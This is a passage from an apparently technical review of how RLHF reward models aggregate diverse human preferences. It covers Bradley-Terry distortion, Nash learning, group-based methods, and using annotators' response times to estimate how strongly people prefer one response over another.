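The text itself can also cause disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models disagree with one another much more on texts that divide human annotators. Ambiguous texts and unclear instructions would produce this pattern, but random slips by tired people would not. The study concerns sorting texts into categories, where taste should matter less than in comparing chatbot responses.

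Some differences in what people want appear without a forced choice. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analyzed 1,500 PRISM participants' descriptions of how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter of the descriptions. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views. Participants also disagreed about whether a chatbot should seem human and how strict its safeguards should be.

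These answers averaged only about 40 words, and two people who coded a sample of them agreed only moderately. But many participants distinguished between what a chatbot should do by default and what it should do on request. Someone who wants short answers unless they ask for detail could choose either response about the necklace, depending on whether they imagine having asked for detail.

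## Average utility across different kinds of user

Suppose every annotator meets the conditions for reading a reward gap as strength of preference, and the noise is the same size for everyone. A reward model fitted to all their choices together still doesn't learn their average strength of preference.

The pooled preference probability is the average of the individual probabilities, each of which is the logistic function of one person's utility difference. The logistic curve is nearly straight in the middle and flat at the ends. Once someone almost always chooses B, a stronger preference for B barely changes the pooled probability, but it still changes average utility.

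Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example with two kinds of user. For 70% of users, A is better than B by 1 (in units of noise), and for the other 30%, B is better by a different amount.

| How much better B is for the 30% | Average utility of A minus B | Preference probability for A | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
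| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |
| 100 | −29.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

The reward model scores A higher in every row, although B has the higher average utility in the last three. The last two rows would produce almost identical data.

Aouad and colleagues also show that standard training multiplies each user's preferences by the average variance of that user's choices, if utilities are weighted sums of features and the differences in features between responses are normally distributed. A user who chooses 50–50 has a variance of 0.25, and one who chooses 95–5 has a variance of about 0.05. As a user's preferences get stronger, the multiplier shrinks as fast as the preferences grow, so the user's influence levels off instead of disappearing. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that training ignores the people who care most. In the last row of the table, A has 51% of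 the choices, but would have 73% if training ignored the 30%.

### Short, medium and long summaries

Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of user and three lengths of summary.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who want detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Users who want brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Users who slightly prefer medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

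Users who want detail and users in the third group each gain 1 unit of utility from a medium summary over a short one, so they choose medium 73.1% of the time. Users who want brevity lose 3 units and choose it 4.7% of the time. Averaged across the three groups, medium beats short 50.3% of the time. It also beats long 50.3% of the time, and short and long split evenly. The Bradley-Terry model fits these percentages exactly by scoring medium 0.013 above the other two, although medium's average utility is 0.33 below theirs.

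The margin is so small that a developer would need about 100,000 comparisons involving medium summaries to distinguish 50.3% from 50% with reasonable confidence. Medium summaries would lose if the third group fell from 33% to 32% of users, or if the other groups valued their favorite length at 4.3 instead of 4.

The same mistake can occur when medium wins by a comfortable margin. If the third group made up 45% of users and the other two split the rest evenly, medium would win 54% of its comparisons. Its average utility would still be 1, compared with 1.1 for both short and long.

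A small margin does little harm if the penalty for moving away from the starting model is large. Suppose the starting model produces each length equally often. With a penalty weight β of 1, the trained model would produce medium summaries 33.6% of the time, compared with an ideal of 26.4%. With β at 0.05, it would produce them 39% of the time, compared with an ideal of less than 0.1%.

### The choice of comparison pairs

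Standard training ranks responses by Borda count, so the ranking depends on which alternatives the annotators see. Shirali and colleagues show how sensitive it can be with two equally common kinds of user:

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of users | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| The other half | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average utility | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

The second response narrowly beats the first, with 50.2% of the choices. But the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it only 52% of the time. The first response therefore looks better the more often the third appears, and it overtakes the second if the third's share of the sampled responses rises from 2% to 4% while the other two remain equally common. This happens even with unlimited comparisons.

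The ranking also depends on how noisy people's choices are. When all three responses are equally common, the first ranks highest, but doubling everyone's noise correctly puts the second on top. With more noise, more of the utility differences fall on the nearly straight part of the logistic curve, where averaging distorts the ranking less.

Shirali and colleagues looked for such reversals in opinion surveys from the Pew Research Center. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four options from A ("very likely") to D ("not at all likely"). They estimated utilities separately for Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and everyone else (7%). Option C had the highest Borda count, although each group ranked it second or third. Option D had the highest average utility. Moving 20% of the probability of appearing in a comparison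 from some options to others also changed which option had the highest Borda count.

When this test was repeated on 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, some change in the sampling altered the ranking on 306 of them (20%) and the top option on 136. In half of the cases, moving less than 23% of the probability was enough.

The survey shows that Borda rankings can be fragile with realistic percentages, but it is weak evidence about average utility because the researchers didn't measure how strongly respondents felt. They used the Luce–Shepard model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options and sets an option's utility to the logarithm of the share who chose it, plus a constant. If 40% of Republicans chose D and 10% chose A, the model would assign D a utility 1.4 higher than A's for every Republican. But some Republicans may want an electric car while others don't, so the estimates confuse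 the share of a group that prefers an option with how strongly its members prefer it.

### Distortion

How much average utility can a developer lose by training on pooled choices? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, answer with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility the method achieves.

A method's distortion is the highest value this ratio can take across all populations, given unlimited data. A distortion of 1 would mean that the method always finds the best policy. In the earlier example, always producing medium summaries gives a ratio of 1.33.

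Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the person chooses A over B with probability σ(k × (u(A) − u(B))). The constant k, which the paper calls β, is the gap between the worst possible response and the best one, measured in units of noise. It is unrelated to the penalty weight. If users choose the worst over the best 1% of the time, k is about 4.6.

Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable when each person provides only one comparison. In their construction, with k = 4.6, there are 100 possible responses. One is worth 1 to a minority of 18.7% and nothing to anyone else. Each of the other 99 is worth 0.1 to the majority and nothing to the minority. When the first response is compared with any of the others, the minority chooses it 99% of the time and the majority 38.7% of the time, for an average of exactly 50%. Both groups are indifferent between the other 99 responses.

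Every comparison in the data is therefore a coin flip, and a developer can only guess which response is special. Its average utility is 0.187, against 0.081 for each of the others, so the guess will nearly always cost more than half of the achievable utility. Making the majority's preference even milder and adding more responses brings the ratio up to

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k)).

This is 2.34 when k is 4.6. It approaches 1 when choices are very noisy and grows without limit as they become perfectly consistent, because perfectly consistent choices give no information about how strongly people feel.

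### Nash learning from human feedback

One method has exactly this distortion, so no method can offer a better guarantee. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and predicts how often people choose one over the other. Because this model doesn't score each response individually, it can represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They then train a language model toward a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Voting theorists call the same rule maximal lotteries.

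In one of their examples, three groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population. Each group is indifferent between most of the responses but always chooses the same response in one pair, and together these preferences form a cycle. With a light enough penalty, a Bradley-Terry reward trains the model to always produce the same response. The Nash policy produces the three responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. A small change in the group sizes would make RLHF switch to another response but would hardly change the Nash percentages.

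Munos and colleagues think the mixture better reflects diverse preferences, which seems reasonable, but the example gives no information about average utility. Someone in the first group always chooses B over A, yet chooses at random between A and C and between B and C. No fixed utilities with the same noise on every pair would produce those choices.

The distortion guarantee holds because the Nash policy wins at least half the time against every policy, including the one with the highest average utility. With k at 4.6, a utility gain of 0.1 over an equally good response adds 11 percentage points to a person's chance of choosing it, and a gain of 1 adds 49. Ten people who each gain 0.1 therefore have about 2.3 times as much effect on the win rate as one person who gains 1. Small gains cannot be overweighted relative to large ones by more than a factor of 2.34, which limits how much worse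 the Nash policy can be than the policy with the highest average utility.

Nash learning limits the errors in the earlier examples but does not correct them. It would always choose medium summaries, because they beat both alternatives. It would also choose A in every row of the 70–30 table.

### RLHF and its worst cases

Without a penalty, RLHF puts all its probability on the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion is then higher than Nash learning's, but at most the square of it. When k is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about k, which is twice Nash learning's.

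| How often a user picks the worst response over the best | k | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper limit for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 12% | 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 12.0 |

With a penalty, Nash learning keeps the same guarantee relative to the best policy that is equally close to the starting model. The distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with k, and it has no upper limit if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently.

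The exponential case needs an unusual dataset. Suppose k is 10 and nearly all comparisons involve an excellent response, C, which the starting model almost never produces, so the realistic choice is between A and B. For almost everyone, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.1 and B is worth 0. One user in 5,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. A and B both lose to C nearly every time, but B wins slightly more often because of those rare users. The reward model therefore scores B higher, and training under the penalty moves toward B, although A's average utility is about 500 times B's. Detecting B's higher win rate in the data would take millions of comparisons.

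In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues have since shown that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the starting model produces. They analyze RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme scores. If both responses in each comparison come from the starting model, distortion grows only in proportion to k, as it does for Nash learning. A mismatch increases distortion, but the paper describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by collecting comparisons of the model's own responses instead of reusing a public dataset of other models' responses.

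### Leaderboards

The same results apply to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley-Terry model to visitors' choices and ranks chatbots by the fitted scores. Suppose one chatbot is slightly better for the 70% of visitors who want conversation, and another is far better for the 30% who want help with programming. The first would win 51% of comparisons between the two, using the figures in the 70–30 table, and would rank higher no matter how much worse it is for the programmers.

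Gölz and colleagues conclude that the top-ranked chatbot could be about k times less useful on average than another chatbot on the list. The ranking also depends on which chatbots are paired, and they note that Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often. For some ways of choosing pairs, the possible loss in average usefulness is unlimited. They did not estimate the loss on the actual leaderboard. They suggest that other ways of combining the votes, such as maximal lotteries, might be more reliable, but leave this as an open question.

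### Typical populations

A worst-case bound does not measure how often bad cases occur. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, provide some evidence on this from 3,369 people who rated four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and used them to simulate one comparison per person. They then computed distortion separately for six overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and people with children, and reported the highest value.

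When choices always followed the ratings, Nash learning had a distortion of 1.28 in its worst group, although the theoretical bound in this case is infinite. With k at 4, the distortion was 1.27, compared with a bound of 2.07. But serving the coffees at random gave only 1.12, so the choice of coffee mattered little. The experiment also kept every policy fairly close to random serving, which limited how bad any of them could be. Distortion could be very different if the choice were between right and wrong medical advice.

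Distortion also depends on what counts as zero utility, which can't be inferred from people's choices. Adding 10 to every utility in the summary example would change none of the choices. The loss from always producing medium summaries would still be 0.33 per person, but the ratio would fall from 1.33 to 1.03. A distortion of 2.34 is therefore alarming only if zero represents something like a useless response.

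### Several labels from the same person

Anonymous choices can't determine the ranking by average utility, so Shirali and colleagues consider what extra information would help. The easiest to collect is which choices came from the same person. Annotators usually judge many pairs anyway, so a developer only has to keep each person's choices linked.

In the example with 100 responses, suppose each person compares the special response with two others. They would choose it both times in 31% of cases, compared with 25% for an ordinary response. The higher figure shows that people disagree about the special response. But it would also be 31% if the minority strongly disliked the response and the majority mildly preferred it. A third comparison would distinguish these cases, because people would choose the special response all three times in 23% of cases if the minority loved it and 19% if the minority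 hated it.

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels to estimate how much the utility difference between two responses varies across people, and add a correction for this variance to DPO. In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three kinds of user, DPO favored a compromise in the middle, while the best policy favored responses on either side of it. The correction moved DPO toward the best policy, and worked better when the researchers set it above the theoretically recommended strength.

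The correction can also make the error worse. In the second row of the 70–30 table, the reward gap is 0.10 and the true average difference is −0.2. If training starts from a gap of zero, the correction at its recommended strength raises the gap to about 0.17. The variance shows that people differ, but not that the smaller group cares more.

A more expensive method gives exact results if the noise assumptions hold. The developer asks one user of each kind to judge every pair and keeps only the unanimous results. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that everyone chooses A rather than B are the product of the individual odds, so the log of those odds is the sum of the users' utility differences. For a medium summary against a short one, the differences of 1, −3 and 1 sum to −1. All three users choose medium 2.5% of the time and short 6.9% of the time, so short correctly wins 73% of the unanimous results.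 But the method discards the other 91% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three kinds of user, any loss that trains a policy directly and always finds the best one must discard every disagreement.

In tests on Llama-3-8B with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length conversations, this loss raised agreement with average utility from 89.6% under standard training to 93.9% for reward models, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The training data came from resampling the three users' choices until all three agreed. In the summary example, that would take about 32 labels per usable comparison.

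They suggest it may be more practical to fit a separate reward model for each kind of user and average the scores. This uses all the data, but each group's scores are measured relative to the noise in its own choices. If one group chooses half as noisily as another, its utilities will look twice as large and count double in the average. Another option is to record how long each choice takes. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses these times to estimate average utility.

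### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues need no extra data, but they make the stronger assumption that utilities are symmetric around their average. This means that for everyone who likes a response more than average, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility.

Their sign estimator therefore fits scores that put as many pairs as possible in the order the annotators chose. Unlike the usual loss, its objective does not depend on the size of the reward gap. This would fix the ranking in the earlier population where 60% valued response A at 10, since A beat both alternatives by majority vote but had a lower Borda count than B. It would not fix the college-aid example, the summary example or the last three rows of the 70–30 table, because in all of them the majority prefers the response with the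 lower average utility. The symmetry assumption rules out a small group with unusually strong preferences.

The researchers tested the method on language-model personas based on real people. The fitted scores disagreed with the personas' average preference on 8% of pairs, down from 12% with standard training. The angle between the estimated and true weights on the features of a response fell from 63° to 41°, which is still a large error.

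In general, the method recovers only the order of the responses. If utility is a weighted sum of known features, the method also recovers the relative sizes of the weights, and the developer can compensate for the unknown overall scale by adjusting the penalty. The method learns slowly. Under the paper's bound, halving the error takes eight times as much data.

### Separate models for separate groups

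An early alternative was to learn several reward models instead of one. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on movie reviews in which a majority group wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted concise text. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive text but not concise text. The paper also proves a lower bound on a group's loss. This bound rises as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of the population shrinks.

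Their method sorts annotators into groups by repeatedly assigning each annotator to the reward model that best fits their choices, then refitting each model to its group. They then train the language model to maximize the utility of the worst-off group. The method requires a separate reward model for each group and enough choices from each annotator to assign them to one.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models without identifying groups of annotators. They train the models so that, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that prefer answer A matches the share of annotators who prefer it. A developer could then train a chatbot with each reward model and show users several chatbots' answers, let users pick a chatbot, or choose one at random for each request.

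The method needs several annotators per pair and a separate round of training for each reward model. Finding a perfect match is computationally intractable in general, but the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. On four datasets, two to four models often matched the annotators better than any single model could, and the improvement leveled off around six models. The comparison favors using several models, because the researchers counted a single model as predicting that either everyone or no one prefers A, even though an ordinary Bradley-Terry model also predicts percentages.

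Matching the shares does not recover strength of preference, because a group that makes up 30% of annotators gets 30% of the weight whether it cares a little or a lot. This matters less if people can choose their own chatbot. In the summary example, everyone could then have their favorite length, and average utility would be 3 instead of 1.33.

Brodkey and colleagues use information about the user directly. The developer lists possibly overlapping groups of users in advance. The method keeps a policy for each group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the policies for their groups. Each group gets the same distortion guarantee as Nash learning, measured against the best single policy for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favorite response that the penalty allows, the group's distortion approaches 1.

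On the coffee data, this lowered the worst group's distortion from 1.28 to 1.08. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated six explanations of why the sky is blue, and the worst group's distortion fell from 1.36 to 1.07. During both training and use, the developer must know each user's groups, which in the coffee study included age and gender. The researchers chose the coffee groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so groups chosen without such information might gain less. They tested only four coffees and six fixed answers, and did not train a language model.

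### Average utility or the worst-off group

All these results about distortion take average utility as the goal. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes that this goal can conflict with protecting minorities from harm. In the coffee study, both methods that served everyone the same mixture raised the average rating compared with random serving, but lowered it for several groups.

The two goals also conflict in the summary example. Medium summaries have the lowest average utility, but they give every group a utility of 1, while any mixture of short and long summaries gives the third group 0. Someone who wanted to protect the worst-off group would choose medium summaries, which standard training also happens to select.

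That conclusion depends on where each group's utility scale starts, as in the college-aid example. If we add 5 to all of the third group's utilities, no one's choices change, but an even mixture of short and long becomes the best policy for the worst-off groups.

Shirali and colleagues use this kind of ambiguity to argue for averages. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' utilities ranks responses the same way for every set of utilities consistent with the groups' choice probabilities. This rules out MaxMin-RLHF's goal of protecting the worst-off group unless the developer has some other way of knowing how well off each group is, but it doesn't show that the goal is a bad one.

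A developer could still give disadvantaged users more weight in the average, which Shirali and colleagues accept as a legitimate policy choice. In the college-aid example, the developer would give low-income students more weight based on their family income, not on anyone's choices between responses.

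## Response time as a measure of strength

An annotator who picks a response within two seconds probably finds the choice easier than one who takes thirty. Annotation software can record this time with almost no extra effort, and annotators don't have to rate or label how strongly they prefer the response.

*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018 working paper; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021) builds on two regularities from psychology. When two options differ more, people choose the better one more consistently, and they choose faster. This happens even when people are only asked which of two numbers is larger. People spend longest on the choices that matter least to them because a small difference takes longer to detect than a large one.

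### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often explain both regularities with the drift-diffusion model. Someone comparing A with B accumulates noisy evidence about which is better. The total starts at zero and wanders at random, but it also drifts at an average rate v, which is positive if A is better and negative if B is. The person chooses A when the total reaches a boundary b, and B when it reaches −b. The drift v represents the difference in utility, and b represents caution, since a person with a higher boundary waits for more evidence. The model gives

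P(A chosen over B) = σ(2bv),

average response time = (b/v) × tanh(bv),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Someone who ignores the times is left with the Bradley-Terry model and a reward gap of 2bv. The table shows both quantities for a boundary of 1.

| Drift v | Reward gap | Preference probability for A | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
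| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Response times are most useful when choices are nearly unanimous. Between the last two rows, the preference probability rises by less than two percentage points, while the average response time falls by half. It would take hundreds of repeated choices to detect that rise in probability reliably.

Response times can also separate caution from strength of preference. If two annotators both have a drift of 1, the one with a boundary of 2 chooses A 98% of the time, and the one with a boundary of 1 chooses it 88% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model would make the more cautious annotator's preference look twice as strong, but that annotator also takes two and a half times as long to choose.

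### What times add to choice frequencies

Even the direction of a preference can be uncertain without response times. Suppose that, because of noise, A seems better by 1 60% of the time and B seems better by 3 the other 40%. The person chooses A more often, although B is better by 0.6 on average. Logistic and normal models rule out this case by assuming that the noise is symmetric, and choice frequencies can't show whether it is.

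Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that response times can settle some of these cases. They assume only that larger perceived differences produce faster choices. If A has been chosen more often than B by every possible time limit, then A must be at least as good on average. In the example, the choices for B come from larger differences and so arrive first. A is therefore behind at the start, and the test correctly does not show that A is better.

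The same test applies to a population if everyone takes the same time over the same difference in utility. In the college-aid example, low-income students would quickly choose the response about the grant, and well-off users would slowly choose the other one. The grant response's early lead would give the developer reason to suspect that the majority's choice has the lower average utility, but it would not prove this, because the grant response falls behind in the end.

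If the noise is symmetric, response times can also show which of two preferences is stronger. Suppose A wins 80% of the choices and is better by d on average. By symmetry, the perceived difference exceeds 2d as often as it falls below zero, which is 20% of the time. These are the fastest quarter of the choices for A, so the 25th percentile of the response times for A is the response time at a perceived difference of 2d. For another pair, where the winner gets 60% of the choices, the matching point is the 67th percentile. The pair with the shorter time at its own percentile has the larger difference in utility. Comparing average or median times could give the wrong answer.

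Both methods need many choices between the same two options, which reward modeling datasets rarely contain. They may be more practical for surveys, where *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times to compare groups' preferences.

### One choice from each person

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, by Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, aims to recover average utility from anonymous people who each make a single choice, which is impossible from choices alone. Each person has their own drift v, but everyone has the same boundary. The estimate of the average drift is

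average of (choice × w(time)),

where the choice is +1 for A and −1 for B. The weight w is a ratio of two infinite series, but for fast choices it is close to b/t − 1/b, where t is the response time. With a boundary of 1, a choice made at time 0.1 has a weight of 9.0, one made at 0.5 has a weight of 1.0, and one made at 1 has a weight of only 0.16.

The proof relies on the choice and the time being independent in the model for a person with a given drift, so mistaken choices take as long on average as correct ones. The average choice is tanh(bv), which flattens out as preferences get stronger. Echenique and colleagues construct the weight so that its average is v/tanh(bv). Multiplying the two averages gives v. Each person therefore contributes a very noisy but unbiased estimate of their own drift, and the average of these estimates approaches the population's average drift, however much people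 differ.

Response times can distinguish the two versions of the earlier population, in which 70% of users prefer A by 1 and the other 30% prefer B by either 10 or 100. A wins about 51% of the choices in both versions, but with a boundary of 1, the minority would take 0.2 units of time on average in the first and 0.02 in the second. In units of the reward gap, the weighted average would approach the correct values of −2.3 and −29.3. If the model holds and data are unlimited, the distortion falls to its minimum of 1.

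The weights depend on the boundary, which the developer has to estimate from the same data. Echenique and colleagues average e^(−λt) over all response times, using a large λ so that only the fastest choices matter. An extremely fast choice requires a lucky run of noise that covers the whole distance b, and the drift has little time to help. How rare such choices are therefore reveals b almost regardless of people's preferences. If L(λ) is this average, then for large λ

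log L(λ) ≈ −b√(2λ) + a constant.

Computing the average again with 4λ doubles the first term and leaves the constant unchanged. Subtracting the second logarithm from the first and dividing by √(2λ) gives b.

On synthetic data, this method's error kept shrinking as the sample grew, while the error of a Bradley-Terry estimate leveled off. In one test the true average drift was 0.25, and by the paper's formula the Bradley-Terry estimate would settle at about 0.22. The researchers generated these data from the drift-diffusion model, so the test checks the mathematics but not whether people behave as the model assumes.

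They also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller amount of money today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. From these choices, they estimated how much weight people give on average to money and to delay. Only the ratio of the two weights could be compared, so they measured the cosine similarity between the estimated and target weights, where 1 means the same direction. With 5,000 choices, the new method reached about 0.998 (an error of about 3.6 degrees), and Bradley-Terry reached 0.993 to 0.994 (about 6.5 degrees).

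The target in this test was an average of Bradley-Terry models fitted separately to each participant. The result suggests that response times can partly replace knowing who made each choice. It can't show that response times measure how much people care, because the target came from choice frequencies.

Echenique and colleagues did not test the method on comparisons of language-model responses. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) extends the idea to models that must adapt to new people from a few examples. It proves that choices alone are not enough in general and that adding response times solves the problem, but its model uses the same fixed boundary for everyone.

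### Other reasons for a slow choice

A choice between two amounts of money takes a moment to read, but two chatbot responses may take several minutes, and the model does not account for that time. Even a constant reading time makes the boundary estimate far too high. With 5,000 choices and the paper's settings, a reading time of 0.5 units would add about 5.3 to the estimated boundary, compared with a true value of 1.25 in the synthetic tests. An appendix gives a correction that uses three values of λ instead of two, but it assumes that everyone spends the same time reading every pair.

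For long responses, Echenique and colleagues suggest treating length as another feature that affects the drift. This doesn't seem to fix the problem, because a term added to the drift pushes the choice toward one response, whereas extra reading time delays the choice whichever response is chosen.

How fast people read and think also matters. If two annotators make the same choices but one takes twice as long, and the developer assumes that both have the same boundary, the slower annotator's choices will count for less than half as much. If an annotator answers the phone in the middle of a comparison, that choice may count for almost nothing.

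Differences in caution are harder to correct. Echenique and colleagues prove that if boundaries differ between people, their basic estimate approaches the lowest boundary in the population. A few careless annotators who click almost immediately could therefore determine the estimate for everyone. If the estimate is 0.5 and a careful annotator's true boundary is 1, the weight on that annotator's choice at time 0.5 falls from 1.0 to 0.008. The researchers suggest estimating separate boundaries for observable groups, such as people who use the same annotation interface.

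The most serious problem for reward modeling is that some differences take longer to find. An annotator can notice a misspelled greeting in two seconds but may need a minute to reach a wrong dose in the third paragraph. If faster choices are read as stronger preferences, the spelling correction would then look more important. An annotator who cares enough about the dose to look it up will be slower still, so a stronger preference can even produce a slower choice. Stated payments avoid this problem as long as the annotator eventually finds the error.

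People could also exaggerate their preferences by clicking quickly. With a boundary of 1, cutting the response time from 0.5 to 0.1 multiplies a choice's weight by nine.

### Ranking comparisons by speed

Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank to depend less on exact response times. The method groups comparisons by annotator, and sometimes also by text length, then ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest. It assumes only that faster choices within a group tend to reflect stronger preferences, so it doesn't treat an annotator's generally slow pace as a sign of weak preferences.

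Training encourages the reward gaps to follow the same order. Each gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and the method adds a dummy entry with a gap of zero at the bottom of the ranking. The probability of the ranking is a product of terms, one for each place:

exp(gap in this place) / sum of exp(gap) over this place and all lower ones.

The loss is minus the logarithm of this probability. Suppose an annotator makes one fast choice and one slow choice. If the model gives the fast choice a gap of 2 and the slow one a gap of 1, the loss is 0.72. If the gaps are swapped, the loss is 1.53, whereas the total Bradley-Terry loss would be the same in both cases. A group with only one comparison has the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can also include comparisons without response times.

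Ranking within each annotator also removes any evidence that one annotator cares more than another overall. Rescaling each person's payments to have the same spread had a similar effect.

Kaufmann and colleagues propose the Pearson distance correlation to measure whether a model has learned strength of preference. It correlates the true and predicted sizes of the utility difference across random pairs of items. A score of 1 means the predicted distances increase linearly with the true ones, and 0 means the two are uncorrelated. The metric ignores the direction of preference, so a model that reversed every preference could still score 1. It therefore has to be reported together with accuracy.

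A positive distance correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model can achieve one just by getting the order right. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be further from C than from B. Suppose the true utilities are 10, 1 and 0, and a model that knows only the order assigns scores of 2, 1 and 0. Its distance correlation is still 0.59.

The metric also requires true utilities, which real datasets lack. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest using a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full dataset as a substitute. This would assume that Bradley-Terry gaps measure strength of preference, which is the point in dispute.

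Their simulations used 50 training comparisons each, with simulated response times.

| How the researchers simulated choices and times | Distance correlation, Bradley-Terry | Distance correlation, ResponseRank | Accuracy, Bradley-Terry | Accuracy, ResponseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.53 | 0.67 | 77.7% | 82.1% |
| Bradley-Terry choices, noisy times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 76.9% | 80.8% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 0.50 | 0.56 | 76.3% | 77.7% |

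ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry's performance with 61–83% of the data. The improvement was smallest under the drift-diffusion model, where response times were the noisiest measure of preference strength. When annotators worked at different speeds, it was essential to group choices before ranking them, because ranking everyone's choices together gave distance correlations of only 0.33 to 0.42, worse than ignoring response times.

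In another experiment, ResponseRank learned rewards for three simulated robots and a driving task. The researchers ranked comparisons by the true difference in reward, so the order contained no errors unless they added noise. Agents trained with ResponseRank finished with a higher average reward than those trained with Bradley-Terry in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and noise level. Each combination had only five runs, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. Without added noise, the simulated swimmer's reward rose from 21 with Bradley-Terry to 168 with ResponseRank, while the walker's fell from 2,532 to 2,364.

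### Agreement in place of speed

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested real response times on MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using one annotator's choice per pair, and ranked the comparisons by several signals. The table gives RewardBench 2 scores averaged over 30 runs.

| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|
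| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6 |
| Random order | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |
| Annotator's label, "slight" or "clear" | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking in a random order, and both did worse than not ranking. The recorded times also include the time annotators spent rating other qualities and writing justifications, so a simpler task might give better results. But this is the only one of these experiments that used real times from people comparing language-model responses, and it does not support using them.

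Agreement among annotators gave the best result. To calculate it, the researchers count a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtract the votes against the chosen response from the votes for it, divide by the number of annotators, and take the absolute value.

This largely brings back the confusion between preference probability and strength of preference. Four annotators who slightly prefer A produce an agreement of 0.5. So do three who clearly prefer A and one who clearly prefers B, although everyone in the second group has a stronger preference. If all four annotators notice a misspelled greeting and call the corrected version clearly better, agreement is 1. If only two notice a wrong dose and the other two call a tie, agreement is 0.5. Training will then push the model toward a larger gap for the spelling correction than for the dose correction.

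The strength labels help a little. If three well-off annotators slightly prefer to leave out the grant and one low-income annotator clearly prefers to mention it, agreement is 0.125 instead of the 0.5 that a simple vote count would give. The result still weakly favors leaving the grant out, which is the wrong direction if the low-income annotator has enough at stake.

Agreement may have improved the scores for reasons unrelated to strength. A single annotator's choice is more likely to be a mistake when the other three disagree with it, so giving such pairs smaller gaps reduces the effect of bad labels. RewardBench 2 tests whether the model scores better responses higher, not whether the gaps are the right size. The method also used information from four people per pair, while Bradley-Terry used one person's choice. Ranking by agreement matched Bradley-Terry's final score with about 30% fewer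 pairs, but those pairs required almost three times as many annotations.

The extra annotations don't fully explain the ranking method's gain. When Kaufmann and colleagues gave Bradley-Terry the agreement scores as target probabilities, it improved by only 0.5 points, which could be chance, while the ranking method improved by 3.0 points. The ranking loss therefore seems to make better use of agreement, regardless of what agreement measures.

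They found agreement useful, so they treat it as a stand-in for true strength of preference when they examine why response times failed. Within each annotator's choices, the typical correlation between time and agreement was only −0.08, while the correlation between time and text length was 0.47. The correlation with length is good evidence that times mostly reflect reading. The correlation with agreement is harder to interpret, because even a perfect measure of how much each annotator cared would correlate poorly with agreement if people often disagreed about the things that mattered most to them.
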